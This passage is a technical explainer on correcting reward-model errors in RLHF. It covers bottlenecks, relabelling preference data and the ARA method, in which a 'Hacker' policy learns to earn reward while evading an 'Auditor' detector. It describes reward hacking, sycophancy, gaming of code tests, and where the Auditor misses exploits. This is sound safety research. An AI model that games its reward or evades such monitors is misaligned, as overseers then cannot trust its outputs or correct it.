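The bottleneck doesn't address biased labels, because a bias helps to predict biased choices. In the length example, knowing which response is longer lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.663. A bottleneck tight enough to drop such a weak predictor will also drop genuine signs of quality that are equally weak predictors. It also can't recover a feature missing from the embedding, because it only removes features.

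### Refreshing the preference data

New comparisons on policy samples reduce sampling error where the policy has moved, and can show that an unfamiliar response is good. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective:

shortfall ≤ C · V / (2τ).

τ is the KL coefficient, and V is the variance of the error that remains in the corrected reward, measured on the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. C is large if that distribution rarely produces responses that the trained policy, the ideal policy or a policy between them would favour. Choosing better responses to label lowers C. But the theorem takes the labels to be the true reward, so the bound says nothing about a bias in the labels themselves.

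The value of new labels therefore depends on who provides them and how developers use them. Suppose reviewers with no length bias relabel 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. Fitting all 10,000 together only reduces the error in the long response's score from 2 points to 1.8. Estimating the effect of length from the reviewers' 1,000 comparisons alone would remove the bias and leave a standard error of 0.25 points. Trusted labels are often more useful for correcting a reward model than as a small addition to its training data.

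Fresh data also only partly correct the error from an omitted feature. If half of the citations in a new set of comparisons are invented, answers with citations win 43% of the time, and a head refitted to that set puts a weight of −0.3 on citations. The policy no longer gains from inventing citations, but it now loses reward for real ones too. Distinguishing real citations from invented ones requires a better embedding or a tool that checks citations.

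### Auditing the reward model during training

Any signal used in training also becomes something the policy is optimized against. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, prepare for this by training a detector against a policy that tries to evade it. Their method, ARA, keeps the reward model fixed and has two stages:

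1. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high reward while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's embedding and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine responses.
2. A new policy trains on the reward r·Aᵏ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine, and k sets how severe the discount is.

In a test on high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored both groups almost equally. At k = 2, a genuine response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. Like Singha's discount for uncertainty, this discount works only if the scores are positive.

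The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better in every column, though the length figures are meaningful only alongside quality. ARA's summaries also matched the reference summaries best.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 |
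| Reward ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Retraining on ensemble disagreements | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 206 | 36.1 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

ARA outperformed retraining on ensemble disagreements. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to exploits within the training distribution, on which reward models with the same biases agree. ARA therefore addresses some errors that leverage and ensembles miss. But an Auditor trained on sycophancy or length bias detected gamed code tests only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55, so it may well miss an unfamiliar exploit.

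Whether ARA can detect a bias in the labels depends on its training examples. The genuine examples are preferred responses from the dataset that also pass a check specific to the task, so they contain some outside evidence. To choose examples of exploits, ARA gives each of the Hacker's responses the score

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is how much the Hacker's response outscores the dataset's preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine of the angle in the embedding between the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response and the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. This C is different from the one in the bound above.

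If annotators preferred a response only for its length, and the Hacker writes an even longer one, the two directions coincide. C is 1 and S is 0 however high the reward, so the response isn't used as an example of an exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures along the preferred direction, or caused by flawed preference data, may need other remedies. The Auditor also uses the same embedding as the reward model, so it can't tell real citations from invented ones if the embedding doesn't encode the difference.

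ARA can also flag improvement as exploitation. A response that outscores the preferred one and differs from it in an unusual direction gets a high S, even if it really is better. A version using only G worked nearly as well in the tests, but it flags any large gain in reward as suspicious. The 500 genuine responses in the detection test came from the preference data, so the test doesn't show how the Auditor handles good responses of a new kind. When Beigi and colleagues raised k above 2, or above 3 for code, hacking kept falling, but so did the policy's useful performance.
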